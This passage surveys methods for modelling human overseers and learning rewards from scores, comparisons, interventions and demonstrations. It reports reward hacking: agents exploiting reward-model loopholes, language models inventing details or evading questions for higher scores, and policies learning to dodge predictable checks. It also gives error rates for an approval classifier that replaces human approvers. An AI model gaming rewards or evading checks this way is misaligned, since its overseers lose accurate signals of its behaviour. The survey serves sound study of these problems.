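Some human-response models predict a score. TAMER learned to predict its trainers' approval and disapproval, and *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) trained a network on scores that people gave continuously with a mouse. Other models predict interventions. The Blocker, for example, estimates which actions the overseer would stop. A model can also predict the action the overseer would choose, as the policy in the Parenting algorithm learns to do. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) predicts both when a person will step in and what that person will then do.

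The effect of a wrong prediction depends on how the agent uses it. In GUIDE, the predicted score becomes part of the reward, so the agent learns to seek out whatever the network overrates. If the agent uses the prediction to filter actions, an error lets a dangerous action through or blocks a safe one. If the prediction is the policy, the agent takes the wrong action.

A model can also give a warning and leave the decision to a person. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, describes AIM, a system that learns an approximation of the person's rule for intervening. AIM requests help when the agent's action seems to differ from the one an expert would take. If AIM is wrong, the person intervenes too late or is called when no help is needed.

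| System | What the model predicts | How the agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Score | Policy (it takes the action with the highest prediction) |
| GUIDE | Score | Reward |
| Reward model of Christiano and colleagues | Comparison | Reward |
| Blocker | Intervention | Filter |
| AIM | Intervention | Warning |
| Parenting | Preferred action | Policy |
| MILE | Intervention and correction | Policy |

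### GUIDE: learning to imitate a trainer's scores

In GUIDE, a trainer watches the agent play and hovers a mouse over a window to give a score between −1 and 1 at every step. People take time to react, so the program assigns each score to what the agent was doing two seconds earlier in a bowling game and one second earlier in the other two tasks. The agent's reward is the trainer's score plus the reward from the game.

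In one of the tasks, Find Treasure, the agent searches a maze it can only partly see. It loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching the treasure. Suppose the trainer gives 0.8 to a step into an unexplored corridor and −0.5 to a step back towards the start. The game's reward is −1 in both cases, but adding the trainer's score makes the totals −0.2 and −1.5, so the agent gets useful feedback long before it finds the treasure. The trainer's score can't exceed 1, so no step short of the treasure earns more than 0 in total, and the agent can't gain by wandering around to collect approval.

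While the trainer is present, a second network learns to predict the score from the state and the action. The researchers hold back one in five recordings to check for overfitting. After ten minutes the trainer leaves, and this network supplies the scores for ten more minutes of training.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithm or the tasks. In bowling, all the methods performed about equally well. In Find Treasure and a hide-and-seek game, GUIDE did better than the same learning algorithm without human scores. With the 15 people who had done best on a set of cognitive tests, its advantage in success rate was up to 30%. GUIDE also reached that algorithm's final performance in half the training time.

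That was about when the trainers left, so they, rather than the network that replaced them, may be responsible for much of the advantage. Zhang and colleagues did not test an agent that continued without the network after the trainers left. They checked the network's predictions only by looking at examples from recordings not used to train it.

### Pref-GUIDE: turning unstable scores into comparisons

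In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) compared different models as replacements for the trainer after the trainer leaves. They reused the scores from the 50 people in the GUIDE study and resumed training from the agents saved at the handover.

Ji and Chen first checked whether the scores were consistent. They used an image-recognition network to plot similar moments of play close together, then coloured each moment by its score. Similar moments often had very different scores, especially in the two maze games. Ji and Chen think that trainers change their standards, rewarding any exploration at first and later expecting the agent to head for its goal. The charts fit this explanation, but they might look much the same if the trainers had lost concentration.

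Pref-GUIDE assumes that a person's standards stay about the same over five seconds, a window that contains ten scores. It compares every pair of scores in that window, 45 in all, and labels the moment with the higher score as better. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, it records a tie. It then trains a reward model on these comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose a trainer gives three successive moments scores of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1. The first two are close enough to count as a tie, and the third beats both. Later the trainer becomes stricter and gives three similar moments −0.30, −0.25 and 0. A network trained to imitate the scores now has both 0.50 and −0.30 as targets for the same behaviour and will probably predict about 0.10, even though the comparisons between the moments haven't changed.

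Performance dropped when Ji and Chen removed the time window and compared scores from anywhere in the session. If the scores varied only at random, distant pairs should be about as reliable as close ones. This test is therefore better evidence of drifting standards than the charts. Performance also dropped without the allowance for ties.

With feedback from the 15 people who scored highest on the cognitive tests, Pref-GUIDE beat GUIDE in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. Comparing scores within a short window removes slow drift, but it can't correct careless scoring from one second to the next.

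A second version of Pref-GUIDE deals with this by voting. Each person's reward model compares pairs of clips from the other people's sessions, and the average vote becomes the label. For example, if 40 of the 50 models score the first clip higher, the label is 0.8 in its favour. A new reward model learns from these labels. Voting beat GUIDE both for the agents of the top 15 people and for those of all 50, and in the two maze games it also beat the expert-designed reward.

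Recording the size of the majority worked better than recording only which clip won. In bowling, training one model on everybody's comparisons together did better than voting, but it did worse in the maze games, where people's judgements conflicted more. But voting needs far more human time than the ten minutes in GUIDE. Fifty people at ten minutes each add up to more than eight hours, though the resulting model can serve many agents.

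### MILE: why people step in, and what it means when they don't

A network trained on scores makes no assumption about why people gave them. MILE, short for Model-based Intervention Learning, starts from a theory of the overseer's decision. People usually can't see a robot's next action before it happens, so they have to rely on their expectation of what it will do. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that a person steps in when their own action seems better than what they expect from the robot by enough to justify the effort:

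P(intervene | s) = Σ π_h(a|s) Φ(Q(s, a) − Q̄(s) − c)

The sum runs over the actions a that the person might take, and π_h(a|s) is the probability of each. Q̄(s) is the average value of the actions the person expects from the robot, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(−1) is 16%. Economists call a model that uses Φ in this way a *probit* model.

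Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. Suppose the person would steer around the jar, and avoiding it is worth 4. Hitting it is worth 0 if it is glass and 3 if it is plastic. If the person thinks the robot has a 50% chance of hitting the jar, the robot's expected value is 2 if the jar is glass and 3.5 if it is plastic.

| Jar | Expected chance of a hit | Effort c | Calculation | Chance of intervening |
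|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 50% | 1 | Φ(4 − 2 − 1) | 84% |
| Plastic | 50% | 1 | Φ(4 − 3.5 − 1) | 31% |
| Glass | 50% | 2 | Φ(4 − 2 − 2) | 50% |
| Glass | 10% | 1 | Φ(4 − 3.6 − 1) | 27% |

The person in the last row rarely steps in because they trust the robot, whether or not it deserves this trust.

The formula also lets the robot learn when nobody intervenes. Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that the person's action is 2 points better than what the person expects from the robot, or no better at all. If intervening takes an effort of 1, the person would do nothing 16% of the time in the first case and 84% of the time in the second. So if the person does nothing, the chance that the robot was doing well enough rises from 50% to 84%. If intervening takes an effort of 3, the chance rises only to 54%, because the person would probably have done nothing in either case. TAMER's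 model, by contrast, is not updated when its trainer gives no feedback.

The robot doesn't know the values in the formula. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose actions with probability proportional to e^Q, which means that

ln π_h(a|s) − ln π_h(a′|s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

The program can therefore replace differences in value with differences in log-probability, much as contrastive preference learning does. It trains two networks, one for the person's policy and one for the person's expectations of the robot. Half of the loss measures how well the networks predict whether the person intervened at each step, and the other half measures how well the policy network predicts the corrections. After training, the robot uses the first network as its policy and no longer needs the second.

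In one test, a real robot arm had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The starting policy had learned from 120 demonstrations but could not complete the task. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three supervised attempts each, while several imitation methods barely improved. MILE also did best or tied for best in four simulated tasks, but those tests favoured it because the simulated overseers used MILE's own formula to decide when to intervene.

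Korkmaz and Bıyık also asked ten people to supervise the arm. Their model predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural-network classifier or always predicting that nobody would intervene. They acknowledge that the model considers only the current situation, although people may wait to see whether the robot recovers. It also assumes that people know what the robot is likely to do.

### How predictable are people's interventions?

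*Q-OIL* tests several rules for the timing of interventions against data from its eight participants, who supervised about 200,000 steps. One rule predicts an intervention when the robot's latest action has a low estimated value. Another predicts one when the estimated value of the robot's situation has risen too little over the last few steps. The table shows how the rules performed on held-out data.

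| Rule | Share of predicted interventions that happened | Share of actual interventions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the participants' average rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| The robot's latest action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| The robot's progress has stalled | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Even the best rule was wrong about five of every six interventions it predicted. *Q-OIL* did not test MILE's formula, which depends on what people expect from the robot, not on what it does. But the progress rule's advantage supports Korkmaz and Bıyık's concern that the current situation is not enough to predict interventions.

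A weak predictor can still be useful to researchers, who often use simulated overseers because real ones are slow and expensive. Four people supervised robots that used six learning algorithms, and the progress rule ranked the algorithms in the same order as they did. The other two rules produced different orders, and the one based on poor actions favoured HG-DAgger. A researcher who simulates people with an unsuitable rule may therefore pick the wrong algorithm.

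In a study of 876 corrections from 120 people, Wang also used the robot's behaviour before each correction as training data. Wang assumed that this behaviour looks a little worse to the person at each step until they intervene. Each step therefore gives a comparison in which the earlier moment is better than the later one. Wang used these comparisons to train a value function separate from the one learned from the corrections.

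Wang then used up to ten seconds of these values to predict how soon the person would step in. Values learned from behaviour before the correction gave the best forecasts, with an average error of 0.94 seconds during model selection. Values learned from the corrections themselves were off by 1.12 to 1.18 seconds. The corrections were better for inferring the robot's intended goal, with a mismatch of 0.07, compared with 0.16 for behaviour before the correction.

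On each task, a combination of the two value functions was not significantly worse than the better one alone, and it outperformed a method based on MILE. It worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in the training data. When Wang shuffled the order of the values, the forecasts got worse for five of the six models, so how the values change over time helps predict the coming intervention.

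All the recordings in this test ended in a correction, so the model only had to predict when a person would step in, not whether they would. A warning system would also need to avoid raising alarms during good behaviour, which Wang did not test. No robot was trained on the learned values, so it is unclear whether they would reduce the number of corrections people have to make.

### What goes wrong after the person leaves

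A model of the overseer gets no new training data once the person leaves, but the agent's behaviour keeps changing. GUIDE's held-back recordings come from the same ten minutes as its training data, so testing on them can't show how the network will score a more skilled agent. MILE has a related problem, because people's expectations of a robot change as it improves. If they come to trust it too much, they stop intervening, and the formula counts the lack of intervention as a sign of good performance.

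Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove people's own mistakes. *Q-OIL* reports that 30.1% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal than before. The average correction would have taken 3.2 times as many steps to finish the task as the best available action, compared with 1.9 times for people's full demonstrations. A network that predicted these corrections perfectly would make the same mistakes. Voting can reduce individuals' errors but keeps any error that most people share.

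The agent can also find the model's mistakes on its own, as the Road Runner agent did when it learned to die in a corner that the Blocker misjudged. The same can happen when the model supplies the reward, and researchers have measured the effect in language models.

### Measuring over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* occurs when an agent's score from a learned model keeps rising but the quality of its behaviour stops improving or falls. The best-known measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements were too expensive for the number of tests needed, so the researchers replaced the person with a large "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised answers for a smaller model's score and checked them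 with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues expressed it as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest learned score. The gold score then follows

R = d(α − βd)

For reinforcement learning, the formula is

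R = d(α − β log d)

The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the first formula. The gold score is then 0.8 at distance 1, peaks at 1.25 at distance 2.5, and falls back to 0.8 at distance 4. Best-of-n sampling reaches the peak with about 1,400 answers per question. Choosing from more answers than that gives a higher learned score but a worse answer.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy had about the same effect as stopping training earlier. The experiments used models from the GPT-3 series. Because the gold model's judgements contained no careless mistakes or changes in standards, the experiments measure only the damage done by optimisation.

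The problem persists in newer models. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from the Qwen and Llama families against learned reward models. They put the learned and gold scores on a common scale and calculated what share of the increase in learned score had no matching increase in gold score. If the learned score rises by 1 and the gold score by 0.4, this share is 60%. After 600 training steps, it was between 41% and 66%. The gold score levelled off and barely fell, which they attribute to a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

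The policies' mistakes depended on which answers each reward model scored highly. Neither reward model checked facts. The one built on Qwen gave high scores to confident details, and policies trained against it invented details for 97% to 100% of questions about things that don't exist, though they had already done so for 83% to 95% before this training. The one built on Llama gave high scores to answers that looked diligent. Policies trained against it explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it, and left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%.

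Quality can also fall instead of levelling off. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a language model trained on medical questions with a written scoring guide as its reward. On a different set of medical questions, its gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while its training score kept rising to 72%. The pattern matches the 2022 experiments, although the reward here did not come from a model of a person.

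One remedy is to collect new judgements as the agent changes, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. This helps for a while. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model learned to predict the scores of an expert model. New scores repeatedly corrected it, but the policy over-optimised each new version within 200 training steps. The policy took longer to over-optimise a version that also learned from the expert model's written comments. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

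Occasional checks during training can also help. Wang and colleagues replaced the learned score of some answers with the gold score, and subtracted a penalty if the learned score had been much too high. Judges preferred the resulting policy's answers about 4 percentage points more often when 20% of answers were checked instead of 2% and the penalty was ten times smaller. When a fixed rule determined which answers to check, slightly more answers than expected fell just short of triggering it, an early sign that policies can learn to avoid predictable checks.

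### An approval classifier in everyday use

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. In its auto mode, a classifier makes these decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the classifier "a substitute for a human approver". It is meant to stop dangerous actions that the user did not intend without interrupting the user for every harmless one. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

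Users had been approving 97% of the requests. A model that learned only to predict their answers could be right 97% of the time by approving everything, so agreement with users would be a poor measure of safety. Anthropic instead published the classifier's error rates on several sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Classifier's errors |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
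| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Allowed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Allowed 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands in a study with paid testers | Allowed 11% |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for an agent that tries to help but goes too far. It comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In the study with paid testers, each of the 1,053 participants saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Of these participants, 13.6% rejected it, while the classifier rejected it 89% of the time. People also became less attentive with repetition, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people with something to lose.

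The study therefore compares the classifier with distracted approval, not with careful review. Anthropic writes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. Anthropic also recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

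## Can one reward function be inferred from every kind of input?

An agent can, in principle, treat every demonstration, comparison, correction and stop as evidence about one reward function the overseer has in mind. Most of the methods so far give each input a separate job, such as training a filter or a reward model. Joint inference needs a formula for each kind of input that predicts how a person with a given reward function in mind would behave. In experiments, combining inputs has cut the number of comparisons needed by half or more, and has let agents make progress in games where they learned nothing from comparisons alone. But an extra input has also made some agents perform worse, often because the algorithm relied on it too heavily.

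### Treating every input as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats everything a person does to guide a robot as a choice from a set of options. For each kind of input, the designer must specify which options the person had and which robot behaviour each option stands for.

The options are easy to identify in a comparison because they are the two clips. When a person switches a robot off, the options are pressing the button and doing nothing. Doing nothing lets the robot finish its planned path, while pressing the button makes it stand still from that point on. The robot can therefore infer from a press that standing still was better than what it was about to do.

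| Input | Assumed options | What the robot infers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The chosen clip has more reward |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The demonstrated path has more reward than the others |
| Push on a robot arm | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly to fit this push, has more reward than it would with any other push |
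| Switching off | Pressing the button or doing nothing | Standing still has more reward than carrying on |
| Praise or punishment | Praising or punishing | The path was better or worse than the person expected |

People don't always choose the best option, so the formula makes better options more probable without making them certain:

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, and the sum runs over all the options. The *rationality coefficient* β measures how reliably the person chooses. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best option. With two options and a β of 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Jeon and colleagues also derive the general formula from the idea that people settle for options that are good enough. If we know only how far people fall short of the best option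 on average, the formula adds no further assumptions about their choices.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a robot carries coffee across a desk, and the overseer may want either caution near the laptop or speed. Each hypothesis starts at 50%, and β is 1. The overseer compares two clips and picks the one where the robot goes around the laptop. If the overseer wants caution, this clip is worth 1 more than the other, and the formula gives a 73% chance of picking it. If they want speed, it is worth 1 less, and the chance is 27%. This choice therefore favours caution by 2.7 to 1.

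Later the overseer stops the robot as it swings the cup over the keyboard. Stopping is worth 1.5 more than carrying on under the caution hypothesis and 1.5 less under the speed hypothesis, so the chances of a stop are 82% and 18%. This favours caution by about 4.5 to 1. If the two inputs are independent once the reward is known, the ratios multiply:

2.7 × 4.5 = 12.15

The probability that the overseer wants caution is then 12.15 / 13.15, or about 0.92.

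The same calculation can give the wrong answer when both inputs come from one judgement. Suppose the overseer stops the robot and is then asked to compare a clip of that moment with another clip. The overseer remembers the stop and answers to match it. The comparison adds no new evidence, so the probability should stay at 4.5 / 5.5, or 0.82. Counting both inputs would wrongly raise it to 0.92.

Methods that produce several comparisons from one intervention, such as Predictive Preference Learning and Wang's method, carry a larger risk. If a Bayesian learner counted one stop as five independent inputs, its odds would rise to 4.5⁵, or about 1,800 to 1, so a single misjudged stop could make the robot almost certain of the wrong reward.

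Independence also fails when people can choose which kind of input to give. If an overseer switches off a robot they could have corrected, they probably thought no correction would work. Jeon and colleagues simulated this in a grid with lava. A robot that took the unused option into account learned more from each input and performed better in new grids. But when the simulated person picked the kind of input at random, treating that choice as informative distorted the robot's inferences about the reward and made its behaviour worse.

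### Demonstrations and comparisons together

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations to the comparison method of Christiano and colleagues. The agent first learned to imitate an expert's recordings of three to nine episodes of each game. It then trained for 50 million steps on a reward model fitted to between 1,133 and 6,800 comparisons. In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the hidden game score.

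In one version, the program also used the demonstrations as evidence about the reward, by pairing clips of the expert with clips of the agent's early play and labelling the expert's clips as better. The other versions used the demonstrations only to train the policy, so most of these results support combining the inputs but don't test joint inference.

With about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations helped most in games where points are hard to find. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained only on comparisons made no progress because most pairs of clips contained no points, so the reward model had little to learn from. In Q\*bert, an agent trained with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons outperformed one trained with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

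In two games, one of the inputs lowered the agents' scores. In the driving game Enduro, the expert averaged 641 points, while agents trained only on comparisons scored about 1,600, so imitating the expert made the agents worse. In Private Eye, agents trained on both comparisons and imitation did much worse than agents trained on imitation alone, unless the program also labelled the expert's clips as better.

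Replacing the program with people gave clearly worse results in three games. People mislabelled 5 to 10% of the pairs, and they also tried to coach the agent. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. Coaching is a problem for joint inference because an expert playing for points and a judge coaching a beginner give evidence about different rewards.

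Ibarz and colleagues also took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, although a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. Their predicted reward rose steeply while their game scores collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes in the reward model. When comparisons continued during training, people or the program could mark such behaviour as bad once it became common, and the researchers saw no lasting exploitation.

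In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) used both demonstrations and comparisons to infer the reward itself. Their method, DemPref, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from an obstacle. It forms an initial belief about the weights from the demonstrations, then refines that belief with the comparisons. The researchers set β to only 0.02 for most demonstrations to keep the initial belief vague.

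In simulation, an agent given one demonstration and 10 comparisons estimated the reward weights as well as an agent given only comparisons, which needed 30 in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing task and 20 in a robot-arm task. Three demonstrations worked better than one in the landing task but worse in the arm task. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm. Several poor ones made the robot more confident in the wrong weights, which the comparisons then had to correct.

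Fifteen people also trained a real robot arm, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They rated the arm's performance higher after the mixed training, and more of them wanted to use that method again. They didn't find it easier, partly because the program took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison. The arm trained only on demonstrations sometimes didn't reach for its target, because it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle.

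Bıyık and colleagues prove that, under their model, collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as collecting them last. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it is collected, but the robot can choose better questions once it has seen one. The advantage in simulation was consistent but small.

### Joining more than two kinds of input

Jeon and colleagues give an example of how three inputs can complement one another. A designer wrote a reward for a robot arm that worked in two training scenes. Many other rewards produced the same paths there but brought the arm too close to a person or a table in two test scenes. The designer then improved one of the arm's paths and answered one comparison. Every reward consistent with the three inputs gave the right path in all four scenes.

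More feedback in a single scene may not remove this kind of ambiguity. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) therefore introduces a method for choosing the environments and the kinds of feedback together, so that each new input rules out more of the remaining reward functions.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested six types of feedback in ten simulated environments: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description assigned a score to a group of similar states and actions. Programs supplied all the feedback, with 10,000 examples of each type, and the researchers trained a separate reward model on each type.

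Other inputs matched or beat ordinary comparisons in all the environments. Descriptions generally worked best, but the simulated descriptions were averages of the true reward, which people would find hard to give. The researchers then averaged the predictions of all six models. The average worked as well as the best single input type for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, but for a two-legged walker it did no better than the typical single type, and sometimes worse. Weighting each model by its confidence did not reliably fix this, perhaps because the models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

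*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) fits a single reward model to demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops at once, with a separate probability formula for each. This differs from averaging separate models, which may each use their own scale. Nobody has to weight the input types by hand, but values such as β must still be set or estimated. The table compares the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward.

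| Environment | Best single type | All four, fitted together | Separate models, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84.1 | 100.0 | 54.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95.0 | 100.0 | 94.1 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 95.3 | 47.3 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 115.7 | 93.5 | 59.9 |

Fitting the types together was better than averaging in every case. But in the landing task, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, and adding the other three types lowered the result. The combined models also received more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues fixed the total amount of feedback, combinations still matched or beat the best single type in the control tasks, including landing. In the grids, using only one informative type often worked better than dividing the feedback among several.

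All the feedback in this test was simulated from the same true reward. It would be harder to fit one reward to people who use comparisons to coach the agent but play to win in their demonstrations, as in the Atari study.

### Learning how reliable each input is

People are more reliable with some kinds of input than with others. Several participants in the study by Bıyık and colleagues struggled to steer the arm but could still say which of two movements they preferred. Many studies nevertheless use the same β for every kind of input.

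In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimate β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. They first tell the person which reward to pursue and observe how often the person's choices fall short of it. In their gridworlds, five responses for each of four known rewards were enough to estimate β. The robot then learned an unknown reward from five more responses.

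When simulated people made many errors, the fitted β gave much better results than a default of 1, and nearly the same results as the true value. Fitting β also helped when the simulated people had systematic biases instead of random errors, and in a study with real people. But it requires extra work from the overseer, and it assumes that the overseer will be equally reliable later, when pursuing their own goals.

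Setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low. Suppose a person picks an option worth 2 less than the best one. The probability of this choice under the true reward is at most e^(−2β), which is 37% if β is 0.5, 14% if it is 1 and 0.005% if it is 5. With a β of 5, one such mistake can almost rule out the true reward. With a low β the robot learns more slowly but can still correct its estimate, so Ghosal and colleagues recommend a low β when nobody can measure it accurately.

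They also found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people chose well, but less informative when people made many errors, even when both types of input had the same β.

A reliable input can partly compensate for an unreliable one. Baur and colleagues made one type of feedback noisier or miscalibrated without giving the model this information. In the cliff and sparse-reward grids, a model trained on all four types of feedback kept at least 90% of its performance when the faulty type was comparisons, ratings or stops. Models trained on the faulty type alone kept between 22% and 79%. But when the demonstrations were faulty, the combined model kept 38% and 50%, about as little as when all four types were faulty.

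Metz and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Noise made their reward models for ratings and comparisons much less accurate, but had less effect on the model for demonstrations, which was less accurate to begin with. The results may differ because the effect of an unreliable input depends on how much is assumed about it. Baur and colleagues treat every step of a demonstration as a separate choice, so one bad demonstration counts as many wrong choices. Metz and colleagues assume only that the demonstration is better than random behaviour, which is usually true even of a poor one.

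### When the model of the person is wrong

A designer can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they did not notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

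In one simulation, a person demonstrated a path in a grid with lava but considered only paths that ended at the goal. A path that avoided the lava altogether ended elsewhere, so the person never considered it. The robot inferred that the person had considered and rejected that path, and it learned a badly wrong reward. Its behaviour then earned 0.67 less than it would have if the robot had known which paths the person was considering, in a grid where reaching the goal was worth 2.

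Such errors are often harmless. Freedman and colleagues also tested five kinds of random error, and the median loss was zero for each. The average loss was much higher for one kind, in which the person lacked the best option and the person and the robot each had options the other did not. In the worst case, the person's choice looks like the worst possible one under the true reward, and the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants.

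The options are especially unclear for interventions. *MAVRL* and the papers by Jeon, Ghosal and their colleagues each use a different formula for a stop. An overseer who reacts late might stop a robot at step 5 for a serious mistake it made at step 3.

- Jeon and colleagues compare standing still with carrying on, so the robot learns only that its plan after step 5 was bad.
- Ghosal and colleagues assume that the person saw the whole plan and chose the best moment to stop. The robot infers that steps 3 to 5 were worth taking, and may give the mistake credit.
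- Baur and colleagues assume that the chance of a stop grows as mistakes accumulate, so the robot places some of the blame on step 3.

MILE's probit model would also account for the effort of intervening and what the person expected the robot to do. Corrections are also hard to interpret. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) describes earlier methods that treat a correction as part of a demonstration, as a deliberate signal about the goal or as a comparison with the original path. It also cites a warning that people may correct a robot for reasons its reward model cannot express. For example, if the model contains only speed and distance, and a person moves the robot's arm because the arm is noisy, the robot will attribute the correction to speed or distance.

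*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) makes the weaker assumption that the person improved on nearby alternatives, not that they considered every possible path. It trains one reward model to score each human input above slightly altered versions of the same movement. Baur and colleagues object that turning every input into comparisons can discard information specific to that input, and that some inputs don't fit this form.

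In a theoretical analysis, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that a very slightly wrong model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reaches a similar theoretical result for the worst case, but also identifies conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. In its experiments with several human biases, the inferred reward consistently improved as the model of the person became more accurate. These results, which concern demonstrations, give designers a reason to improve the model but don't guarantee that it is accurate enough.

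A robot can detect some of these errors itself. If a person chooses something outside the robot's assumed set of options, the model must be wrong, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should fall back on a safe default policy. The peanut shopper's choice would not trigger this check, because the expensive packet was in the assumed set.

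## When should the agent ask for help?

An agent should ask for help when its situation is unfamiliar or when it is likely to fail in a familiar one, and it must ask early enough for a person to respond. Agents that choose when to ask have learned more from the same amount of expert attention than agents whose experts watched constantly, though most of this evidence comes from simulated experts. If mistakes are irreversible and the agent starts with no knowledge of its environment, it cannot learn safely without help. In theory it can ask less and less often, but in complex environments the existing guarantees hold only if people answer an impractical number of questions.

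### Watching constantly or waiting to be asked

In a *person-led* design, such as Human Intervention RL or HG-DAgger, the overseer decides when to step in, which takes constant attention and gets harder with every extra robot. In an *agent-led* design, such as the Parenting algorithm with its familiarity rule, the agent decides when to ask. The overseer can do other work between requests, but nobody steps in if the agent doesn't recognise a danger.

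Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, measure the burden on the person as

B = C × (L + I)

Here C is the number of times the person takes over, L is the time lost in switching control back and forth, and I is the average number of actions the person takes each time. If each switch takes 10 time steps, four takeovers of 5 actions each take 4 × (10 + 5) = 60 steps, while one takeover of 20 actions takes 10 + 20 = 30, although the person performs 20 actions either way. The formula leaves out time spent watching, so it understates the burden of person-led designs. It also leaves out any harm that occurs because the agent did not ask.

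### Novelty, risk and a fixed budget

One way to detect an unfamiliar state is to train several policies on different samples of the same demonstrations and see whether they agree. If three policies propose moving a gripper 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 centimetres to the right, their variance is 0.007. If they propose 2 centimetres left, no movement and 2 centimetres right, the variance is 2.7, and the robot probably has no suitable example to follow.

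An agent that asks for help only in novel situations won't ask in familiar but difficult ones, such as moving a fork close to someone's mouth. An earlier method, SafeDAgger, instead predicts how far the robot's action is from the one the person would take. Hoque and colleagues object that a large difference is harmless while an arm moves through empty space but matters a great deal when the arm grasps an object.

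Their own algorithm, ThriftyDAgger, combines novelty with an estimate of risk:

risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

Q estimates the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal. Because of the discount, a state far from the goal looks somewhat risky even if success is certain. The estimate also covers only task failure, so a robot that knocks over a cup but still reaches its goal doesn't count as risky.

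The user sets a budget, such as 1% of time steps. The algorithm then sets a novelty threshold and a risk threshold, each of which 1% of the robot's past states exceed. The robot asks for help when its current state exceeds either threshold. It takes back control only when its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median for its past states, so the person takes over less often but for longer.

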